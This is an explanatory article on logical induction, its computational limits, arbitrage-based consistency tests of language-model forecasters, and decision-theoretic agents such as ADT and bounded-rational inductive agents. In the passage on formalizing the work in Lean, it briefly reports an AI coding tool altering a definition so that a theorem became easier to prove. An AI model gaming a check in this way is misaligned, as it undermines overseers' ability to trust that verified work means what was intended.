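The allowance helps with ties. Suppose two actions are equally good and a program's estimates of their values both converge to 0.5. The higher estimate may keep alternating between the two actions forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. If the program switches only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2, it eventually stops switching, and its final choice is within ε of the best. This makes the near-optimal recursive version limit-computable.

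The limits of LIA's prices, which are also limit-computable, match Solomonoff's predictor M at predicting bit sequences, up to a constant. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, … that the axioms never mention, and read them as the bits of an unknown sequence. They prove that the limiting price of any finite string of bits x is greater than C × M(x), where C is a fixed positive number. The total log loss of the limiting prices over a whole sequence therefore exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/C) bits. No such bound holds in the other direction, because the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete, consistent theories of arithmetic, and M does not.

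### What does AIXItl prove?

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, where t is a limit on computing time per cycle and l is a limit on program length. Its candidates are programs that each propose an action and estimate the total reward they will collect. AIXItl first searches for proofs, up to a chosen length, that a candidate never overestimates its expected reward under AIXI's weighting of environments. In every cycle, it runs the candidates that have such a proof and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

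Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any candidate within the limits that has a short enough proof. This theorem is specific to AIXItl and does not follow from AIXI's optimality. It does not establish how much reward AIXItl loses compared with AIXI, and it does not cover an excellent program if no short proof shows that the program's estimates are modest.

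The guarantee is closer in form to the logical induction criterion than to AIXI, because it compares a program with every rival in a limited class. Its computing requirements are similar too. Each cycle takes roughly t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 bits and t = 1,000 steps, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 million years for one cycle.

### Why must a logical inductor be slower than its traders?

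A trader with time to run the market's program can exploit the market by betting on χ, the sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It is enough for the program to compute the price of χ within some polynomial limit, such as n³ steps on day n, on infinitely many days, even if not on every day. The trader runs the program up to that limit each day, and bets only if the program finishes and the deductive process has settled the trader's previous bet.

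So whichever polynomial limit we choose, a logical inductor must exceed it on all but finitely many days.

The extra computing time visibly affects the price of χ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 50 cents. It ends up slightly above or below, in a way that no fast trader can profitably predict. But the criterion does not protect against a rival whose computer is fast enough to run the market's own program.

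This argument gives a minimum running time, and LIA's actual running time is probably far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues call the actual running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which LIA lists traders and tries prices. If the traders' orders involve 10 sentences and MarketMaker tries prices in whole cents, there are 101^10 price lists to try, or about 10^20. At a billion lists a second, trying them all would take about 3,500 years, and later days need finer steps than a cent.

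Some of this computation is avoidable. MarketMaker limits the combined trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, but the proof only requires the daily limits to have a finite total. The limits 1/(n(n+1)) also add up to $1. On day 30 they allow a gain of about a tenth of a cent, compared with about a ten-millionth of a cent under MarketMaker's limit. A program with the looser limits still meets the criterion exactly.

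### Why are the prices hard to find?

A better search might replace brute force, but there is evidence that no search is fast in every case. MarketMaker can also find approximate fixed points of other maps, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

Any continuous map f from a price cube to itself defines a trader that responds to a price list V by ordering f(V) − V. If f raises a sentence's price by d, the trader buys d shares of that sentence. The price must have been at least d below $1, so the trader gains at least d² if the sentence is true. If f lowers the price by d, the trader sells d shares and gains at least d² if the sentence is false. In the world most favorable to the trader, its total gain is therefore at least the sum of all the d². MarketMaker finds prices at which this gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so f hardly changes them.

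Problems of this kind belong to the class PPAD, which contains every problem that reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that maps made from very simple arithmetic already include the hardest cases. A trading strategy can express such maps because it may add and multiply prices.

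The same paper uses an observation by Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale about learners that choose a point x in each round. A learner's *regret* towards a map f is how much more it would have earned by playing f(x) every time it played x. If we reward the learner for moving in the direction f(x) − x, switching from x to f(x) would have earned it an extra |f(x) − x|² in each round. If the average regret is small, then in some round x was already close to f(x). Any fast method for keeping this kind of regret low would therefore find fixed points quickly.

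Calibration leads to the same difficulty. Suppose an opponent draws each outcome with probabilities f(p) that depend continuously on the forecast p. When the forecasts cluster around some p, the outcomes occur with frequencies near f(p). Calibration requires frequencies near p, so p must be close to f(p). Hazan and Kakade (2012) study a smooth form of calibration in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*. They prove that if a forecaster could reach low error in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the desired precision, then randomised programs could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that this is possible. For yes-or-no events, a binary search finds a suitable forecast, but LIA has to set many related prices at once.

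This evidence is weaker than the argument from χ. No one has proved that PPAD problems are hard. Even if they are, LIA runs MarketMaker only on the combined orders of its traders, and these may be easier to solve for than the worst case. Some other algorithm might also meet the criterion without solving a fixed-point problem every day.

### Could a program use fewer traders?

One way to make LIA practical is to weaken the criterion and then meet the weaker version exactly. For example, a program could combine a thousand chosen traders and never add more. The proof for LIA still shows that none of the thousand exploits the market. If the traders have equal weights, one with a budget of $1 can never gain more than $6,000.

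The properties such a program inherits depend on which traders are on the list, because each theorem about logical inductors relies on a trader that would exploit any market that violated it. For example, if the price of φ keeps swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents, a trader that buys one share when the price is low and sells it when the price is high makes nearly 20 cents on every swing. If this trader is on the list, the $6,000 limit allows roughly 30,000 swings. The theorem that prices converge for every sentence requires a trader for each sentence and each pair of prices, so no finite list can guarantee convergence.

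A designer would decide which mistakes matter and include a trader for each. The program would still provably meet the criterion with respect to those traders, but it would no longer learn patterns that the designer did not anticipate.

### What do mathematicians want from logical inductors?

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) surveys problems in AI safety for mathematicians and brings in logical induction only for the case where two programs read each other's source code and then choose whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which concerns what can be proved in arithmetic about proofs in arithmetic, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. But FairBot considers only whether it has found a proof, and a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before any proof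 is available. Levine suggests using a logical inductor's price for the sentence "the opponent cooperates" as that degree of confidence.

The criterion helps little with a single game, since it permits any price on the day of the game. It would help more with an endless series of opponents whose behaviour follows a pattern. None of the survey's eight open problems is about logical inductors. The nearest is how long a proof FairBot must be ready to search for before two copies cooperate. An answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Logical induction lacks a similar budget for how much computing it needs before its prices become useful.

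The survey also shows why any claim that a program inherits theorems needs careful checking. While auditing the FairBot problem, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and other researchers have since proved a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

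Levine describes no Lean proof about logical induction, but a Manifund funding proposal, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, lists the topic as a candidate for formalization. The applicant, a mathematician, asks for between $7,000 and $30,000 and plans to write the definitions and theorem statements by hand while AI systems write most of the proofs. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, and the applicant has seen an AI coding tool change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. This could happen with logical induction because its criterion depends on a chain of definitions. If a formal version valued shares in worlds that agree with every theorem, instead of only the published ones, it would define a different criterion, and the proof for LIA would not apply to it.

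### Testing language models by arbitrage

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the betting idea to existing language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked the models for the probabilities of related events and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on the inconsistencies.

Paleka and colleagues treat a model's probabilities as opening prices in an automated market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and gains about one cent either way. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if the trader can guarantee a profit of at least one cent. This measure is stricter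 near the extremes. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they let the trader gain almost 6 cents.

The researchers used ten checks, each based on a law of probability. For each check, they gave most of the models 200 sets of questions derived from prediction markets and 300 from news articles. The table shows the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, on five of the checks.

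| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, then A is no likelier than B | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" is within the range that A and B allow | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

We can infer little about current models from these rates, but the method does not depend on the model. It also gives results immediately, whereas accuracy can't be measured until the events have happened. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. Across the models, failures on the last check in the table correlated with squared forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of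 models was small, and part of the correlation may arise because stronger models do better at both tasks.

Like the criterion, the test treats probabilities as prices and focuses on logical relations between sentences. It has no deductive process and no sequence of days, and it replaces all fast traders with ten fixed patterns. A single certain profit counts as a failure, as in a Dutch book. LIA could fail every check on its first day and still be a logical inductor. A model that always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording checks, although a trader could exploit such prices over time.

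Paleka and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistencies. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, prompts a model with several related questions, finds the consistent prices that would give the trader the largest certain profit, and reports those prices as its forecast. With GPT-4o mini as the model, the program's forecasts became more consistent on the checks it corrected for, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A trader that looks only for contradictions between prices has no information about which price is wrong. In LIA, other traders can supply that information by betting on patterns in the truth values that sentences turn out to have.

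## Can an agent simply act on a logical inductor's probabilities?

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, and the obvious way to build an agent around one fails. Each day, such an agent would use the inductor's probabilities to estimate the utility of each available action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Scott Garrabrant with pointing out two problems with this design in 2017. The agent never sees the results of actions it does not take, so its estimates for them can stay wrong forever. It also cannot commit to a plan from the standpoint of someone who has not yet done a calculation.

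Suppose the agent's utility lies between 0 and 1. To estimate it on day 4, the agent averages the prices of "my utility is above 0", "above ¼", "above ½" and "above ¾". Prices of $1, 90 cents, 40 cents and 10 cents give an expected utility of 0.6. On later days it uses a finer scale. To estimate the utility of an action, it replaces each price with a conditional one. For example, it divides the price of "I take this action and my utility is above ½" by the price of "I take this action".

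### What the inductor does not supply

An agent usually needs to think about some questions more than others. Suppose it has until noon to decide whether to bet on one remote digit of π. It can run the inductor longer, but it can't direct the traders to that digit, so the extra time is spread over everything they trade. An agent might use a partly trained inductor to choose which calculation to do next, but nobody has worked out how.

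Dividing by an action's probability causes a deeper problem. A logical inductor conditioned on a fixed, consistent assumption is still a logical inductor, but the agent is a program, so if it takes the $5 today, Peano arithmetic can refute "the agent takes the $10 today", and that assumption is inconsistent. If the agent takes the $5 every day, the inductor learns the pattern, and its probability for "the agent takes the $10 today" approaches zero. The estimate for the $10 is then a ratio of two quantities that both approach zero, and no theorem about logical inductors guarantees that such a ratio is sensible.

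Mathematicians do reason well about some false suppositions. In 1993, a mathematician could have explained what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, starting with a kind of elliptic curve that many believed could not exist. Once the theorem was proved, any sentence could be derived from the supposition that it was false, because a contradiction implies every sentence. An inductor's conditional prices may well be reasonable while a question is open, but the logical induction criterion does not guarantee it.

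### Choosing between $5 and $10

Suppose an agent chooses every day between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its utility is 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10, and it takes the $5 only if its estimate for the $5 is higher. Garrabrant showed that some logical inductors lead this agent to take the $5 day after day:

1. Build an inductor like LIA, but give one trader most of the money. The criterion does not forbid this.
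2. Each day, this trader bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. Each bet is conditional, which means that it is void if the agent does not take the action in question.
3. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent's estimates are about 0.5 for the $5 and about 0 for the $10.
4. The agent takes the $5 and gets 0.5.
5. The bet about the $5 was accurate, and the bet about the $10 is void. The rich trader has lost nothing and can do the same tomorrow.

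A better-informed trader cannot profit from the mistake. Suppose "I take the $10" costs 1 cent and "I take the $10 and my utility is above ½" costs a hundredth of a cent, so the conditional probability is 1%. The trader buys 100 shares of the longer sentence and pays for them by selling one share of the shorter one. If the agent takes the $10, the trader collects $100, owes $1 and gains $99. But the agent always takes the $5, so all the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing.

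The two sentences are true in exactly the same cases, so the trader could instead bet on any gap between their prices, as it would with φ and "not not φ". This pushes the *difference* between the prices towards zero, but the conditional probability depends on their ratio. If the prices are a millionth and a ten-billionth of a cent, they are almost equal, but the conditional probability is still one in 10,000.

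We could fix this example by requiring prices to obey propositional logic exactly and to be $1 for every published sentence, because the agent can easily prove what each bill is worth. That would not help when the agent has to learn from experience what an action leads to, which is when an inductor would be most useful.

The criterion alone does not exclude inductors that get stuck like this. The rich trader may seem contrived, and perhaps most inductors would never get stuck, but their behaviour is hard to analyse in detail. Giving other traders the money to keep the price of "I take the $10" above some minimum would not be enough, because the rich trader loses its conditional bet only if the agent actually takes the $10, however high that price is.

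### The same mistake without probabilities

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that makes the same choice by searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. The agent takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose the agent can find a proof of S. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove that a proof of S would make S true can also prove S. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. More thought does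 not correct the error, because S is true.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a related case, in which a procedure searches for the best choice available to a program. The choices are High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. The procedure tries the outcomes from best to worst and accepts the first choice that provably leads to the outcome being checked. Arithmetic can prove that the program does not return Medium. It can therefore also prove that "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3", because the condition is false. The procedure may then recommend Medium, although High is better.

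Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of logical uncertainty might clarify such problems. Logical induction, which appeared a year later, provides a number where ordinary conditional probability would require dividing zero by zero, but in the choice between the bills that number can be just as misleading as the proof of S.

### Why some uncertainty is not enough

A real agent can't be certain of its next action, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but not necessarily useful. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt its circuits. Given that it takes that action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. The best action therefore looks bad because of the damage that would have caused it rather than the action's own consequences.

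Conditioning can also mislead an agent whose probabilities are all accurate. In another of their examples, an agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this. Once it arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so an agent that compares these losses pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and because the agent would pay, the researcher can demand the money whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

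### Forced exploration

The most direct fix for the $5 and $10 problem is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $5 if the price of "I take the $5" is below 1 cent, and takes the $10 if the price of "I take the $10" is below 1 cent. Otherwise it compares its estimates as before.

If the agent has come to prefer the $10, "I take the $5" is true exactly when its price is below 1 cent. It therefore behaves like the self-referential sentence χ, with a threshold of 1 cent instead of 50. The agent explores on roughly 1% of days, and no fast trader can profit by predicting which ones. If the agent started out preferring the $5, it would sometimes take the $10 in the same way. The rich trader would lose its bets on those days, and the estimate for the $10 would rise. The agent ends up taking the $10 on nearly all days.

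The exploration has to be unpredictable. If traders could predict which days were for exploring, they could treat those days as a separate case, and prices on ordinary days might not reflect anything learned from exploring.

One problem with exploration is that a single action could do irreversible harm. Another is that exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Stealing could look profitable because a theft that happens only through random exploration might go unpredicted or unpunished, but an applicant who steals as a policy won't get the job.

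Garrabrant puts numbers on the difference by adding a bonus to the choice between the bills. The agent now receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the inductor's probability, that day, that it will take the $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards an agent for being expected to take the smaller prize. With 1% exploration, the average results are:

| The agent usually takes | Average bill | Average bonus | Total |
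|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5.05 | $99 | $104.05 |
| $10 | $9.95 | $1 | $10.95 |

The agent nevertheless learns to take the $10. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus on an exploration day is the same whichever bill the agent takes. An agent that usually takes the $5 finds that it earns $5 more on those days by taking the $10. It switches, the inductor learns to predict the switch, and the bonus disappears. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy its choice.

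Exploration can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the Troll Bridge puzzle, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, and exploring can count as one. An agent that crosses only when exploring would learn that crossing is dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that one can pass this test by loosening the connection between what an agent supposes and what it can prove. It looks for a solution that keeps the connection, so that proved sentences still get probability 1.

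### Randomised actions

An agent could randomise every choice, with probabilities that depend on its estimates, instead of overriding its own choices. This helps if the source of randomness is independent of the environment. Oesterheld and colleagues use a choice between two options to illustrate the difficulty for agents that do not randomise. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and nothing otherwise.

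An agent that takes A gets 50 cents when B would have paid $1, and an agent that takes B gets nothing when A would have paid 50 cents. Its regret, the amount by which the other option would have beaten its choice, is therefore always 50 cents. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose, and the run that determines B's payoff uses a separate coin, both options are worth 50 cents on average, so the agent has no regret on average.

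But it has also gained nothing, since an agent that always takes A earns the same 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should *require* randomising to reduce regret, mainly because low regret can mean low earnings. In the Newcomb example, taking the $5 instead of the $10 costs $5 whatever the day's bonus is, so an agent can bring its average regret to zero only by taking the $10 almost always. It then earns about $10 a day, while an agent that always took the $5 would have $5 of regret every day but earn nearly $105.

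Garrabrant also found the need for randomisation unsatisfactory. Oesterheld and colleagues, however, conjecture that logical inductors with random or pseudo-random choices could be used to build agents that meet the criterion they propose, which refers only to rewards that the agent actually receives.

### Choosing a policy before knowing the facts

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if a predictor can foresee the agent's exploration. Suppose a bit is chosen each day, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent learns the bit before choosing a bill, but a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

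The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. Ignoring exploration, this earns $5 half the time and $110 half the time, for an average of $57.50. But an agent that estimates the value of each action after seeing the bit always takes the $10 and averages $10. When it sees a 0, no bonus is at stake, so the $10 is better. When it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0. Before seeing the bit, the agent would have wanted to commit to the better policy, so by its own estimates it should replace its decision procedure.

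The same conflict arises whenever someone benefits from keeping secrets. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating his honest belief. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she hides a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

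An agent using *updateless decision theory* handles such cases by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, based on its beliefs before it observed anything. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations, but not the other way round. A Bayesian agent's earlier beliefs are its prior, which already covers every possibility.

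A logical inductor has no such prior. Its first day's prices may be nonsense, and its later prices improve through calculation, which nobody knows how to separate into a prior and a list of observations. One proposed repair is to let an early stage of the inductor, which has done little computation, choose the policy and a later, better-informed stage carry it out. It is hard to choose how early the first stage should be. Suppose the hidden bit is whether some digit of π is odd. With too little time, the early stage's probabilities may not reflect how the game works, but with too much it may compute the digit and then have the same incentive as the later stage. *Embedded Agency* raises the more general worry that an earlier self may not have thought of the possibilities that matter.

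### Asymptotic decision theory

Other proposals change how the agent estimates the results of actions. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, outlines agents that learn from what other agents in the same family did and from what various traders predicted. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* sets out and criticises a more developed proposal, *asymptotic decision theory* (ADT).

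ADT starts with a finite list of models of the environment. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns a utility, possibly with some randomness. The question "what would happen if I took the $10?" then means "what does this function return for the $10?", which has a definite answer whatever the agent does. Each day, ADT proceeds as follows:

1. Apply each model to ADT's own program, and keep the model only if the expected result is close to the utility that the inductor expects in reality.
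2. For each remaining model, estimate the utility of choosing the best strategy according to that model.
3. Follow the model that promises the most.

If a model wrongly predicts high utility, its predictions for ADT diverge from the utility ADT actually gets, and the first step eventually removes the model. The agent therefore does not need to explore.

This helps with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. One action pays $1,000, and the other pays $1 million times the predictor's probability that the agent will choose it. An exploring agent ends up with $1,000, because the predictor can't foresee its exploration. An accurate model in ADT's list gives each strategy to the predictor as well as to the agent, so it shows that always taking the second action earns $1 million. If ADT learns to use that model, it gets the million. The writeup also gives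 a 90% chance that ADT resists a form of blackmail like the scandal letter, but ADT does not solve the problem of the hidden bit.

ADT's optimism works only if the list of models is finite. Otherwise, an agent could face a button that always gives an electric shock, with an infinite list of models that each predict a different number of shocks followed by endless rewards. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts a reward for the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. ADT also considers each decision separately, so it cannot plan a sequence of them.

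The original optimality theorem for asymptotic decision theory (ADT) was wrong. Suppose an agent and its copy each choose one of two moves, and the agent earns 1 if the moves match and 0 if they don't. A strategy of always choosing the first move earns 1, as does always choosing the second. But the original version of ADT mixes strategies of equal value, so the agent and its copy each choose at random, match half the time and earn ½ on average.

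A different counterexample applies to any method that treats the environment as a function of the action. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent will *not* take, and one of the boxes is itself worth $10. The agent correctly calculates that the other box would have held $1,000, so it keeps changing its choice and earns about $5 a round. Always taking the plain box would earn about $500 from the same predictor.

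The writeup proposes to exclude such environments with a condition it calls "regret-free", and conjectures that ADT would then do as well as an agent that follows any one of the models that keep passing the test in step 1. Its author suspects the conjecture is false, because two copies of ADT playing chicken may be a counterexample. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves the narrower result that ADT's average shortfall against an agent that follows a given model goes to zero if the model passes two tests and the inductor learns both the utility and that agent's behaviour.

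## Can a whole agent be given a criterion of its own?

A program can meet a criterion that covers choices as well as beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues state one in their theory of boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs), where they judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. An older proposal defines the ideal agent as the best program for a particular machine. Such a program always exists, but it is usually hard to find.

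### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. But calculating that action takes time, and the moment to act may pass. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find perfect moves, but it would run out of time. In their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian addressed this problem by comparing programs instead of actions.

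The definition of bounded optimality starts with a machine and a set of environments, each with a probability. Every program the machine can run has an average utility over these environments, which accounts for any time the program spends computing. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for that machine has a higher average utility.

A machine with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since this number is finite, at least one program has the best average score in tournament chess. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't help anyone find that program. Suppose the only decision is a bet on whether the 10^100th digit of π is odd. Either "bet on odd" or "bet on even" is the best program, but the designer can't tell which. Oesterheld and colleagues say that bounded optimality moves the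 decision problem from the agent to the design of the agent.

Russell and Subramanian find the best program for some simple agents, such as a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. In one example, the agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25, the most any sequence can achieve. In a simulated mail sorter, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

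These solutions rely on a short list of procedures with known speeds and qualities. For larger sets of programs, Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to reach, and they suggest a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, in sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well as any other program once we run it on a machine faster by some fixed factor. When the deadline is unknown, they build such a program by running, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the three-procedure example, a machine four times as fast is enough.

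### Choices, estimates and promises

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by how it learns over an endless series of decisions. They give up on prescribing the best use of, say, 10 hours of computing on a single problem. In return, they can describe one program that meets their criterion in any environment.

On each day t, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one, and states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will receive. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 before the next decision. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. The agent tries to maximize only the current day's reward, regardless of the effect on later rewards.

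The agent's rivals are *hypotheses*. Each day, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1 for taking it. The theory works with any list of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within a certain time limit. An agent is a BRIA for that list if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T days must, as T grows, eventually stay below any positive number.
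2. It covers every hypothesis on the list, in the sense defined next.

A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent on a day when its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of days on which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended. The *record* of the hypothesis is the sum of reward minus promise over the test days so far. The agent covers the hypothesis if either the hypothesis outpromises it on only finitely many days or the record falls without limit along the days when the hypothesis outpromises it. So if a hypothesis keeps outpromising the agent, the agent needs evidence that the promises are too high, which it can get only by repeatedly doing what the hypothesis recommends.

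Each condition alone is easy to meet. An agent that always estimates 1 is never outpromised, so it covers every hypothesis, but it overestimates unless it earns the maximum reward. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but any hypothesis that always promises 0.1 outpromises it every day.

Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most when tested can favor a worse one, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. One hypothesis picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above 0.5, or the highest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first hypothesis when the options are 0.3 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The second looks better only because it was tested on better options. Any fixed schedule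 of tests can be biased in this way in some environment. Promises remove the bias because each hypothesis is judged by whether it earns at least what it promised for that particular day.

### A bet on π and an adversarial offer

Suppose that on day t the agent can take a sure payment or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, it should take the bet when the sure payment is 0.3 and refuse it when the sure payment is 0.6, for an average of 0.55. The criterion leads to this behaviour in stages:

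1. The ban on overestimation does not restrict choices by itself. The agent could bet every day and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, as its rewards do.
2. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always 0, so it can outpromise the agent on only finitely many days. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the sure payment, and to avoid overestimating, it must earn at least 0.45 on average. It could still do this by always taking the sure payment.
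3. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The agent can't choose test days on which the digits are unusually low, so the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, and the record rises. The agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument works for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
4. In the limit, the estimates are therefore at least 0.5 on days when the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 on the other days. The agent has to earn the average of these, 0.55, which it can do only by choosing correctly on nearly all days.

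"Nearly all days" means that the share of exceptions approaches zero, although there may be infinitely many of them.

The criterion also handles the adversarial offer from the last section, in which option A is worth 0.5 and option B is worth 1 only if the agent's program would choose A. No agent could know every logical fact and always take the better option here, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would be better.

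A BRIA avoids this contradiction because its criterion uses only the rewards of options it takes, and B gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it. Taking A always delivers the reward promised by the hypothesis "take A, promise 0.5", so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.5 or above. To get that much reward, the agent must take A on nearly all days.

### An auction that meets the criterion

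Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion by holding an auction among the hypotheses every day. Each hypothesis has some virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Every hypothesis also receives an allowance. Without one, a good hypothesis that was unlucky at the start might never be able to bid again. Over time, each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total, but the average amount handed out per day must approach zero. One allowance that satisfies both requirements gives hypothesis i this amount on day n:

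A(n, i) = 1/(n × i²)

For example, suppose one option always pays 0.2 and another always pays 0.6. Hypothesis 1 recommends the worse option and promises 0.9. Hypothesis 2 recommends the better option and promises 0.6. Their allowances on day n are 1/n and 1/(4n). Neither has any money on day 1, so they tie, and we let hypothesis 1 win.

| Day | Bid of hypothesis 1 (inflated) | Bid of hypothesis 2 (accurate) | Agent's reward |
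|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

Hypothesis 1 starts day 2 with 1.2, from the first day's reward and allowance. It pays 0.9, gets back 0.2, and soon runs low. From day 6 on, hypothesis 2 can always afford its full bid, so hypothesis 1 wins only when its allowance has lifted its wealth above 0.6. This takes longer each time because the allowance shrinks. After day 9, hypothesis 1 wins on days 14, 21, 32 and 48. It wins on 17 of the first 1,000 days and on about 34 of the first million.

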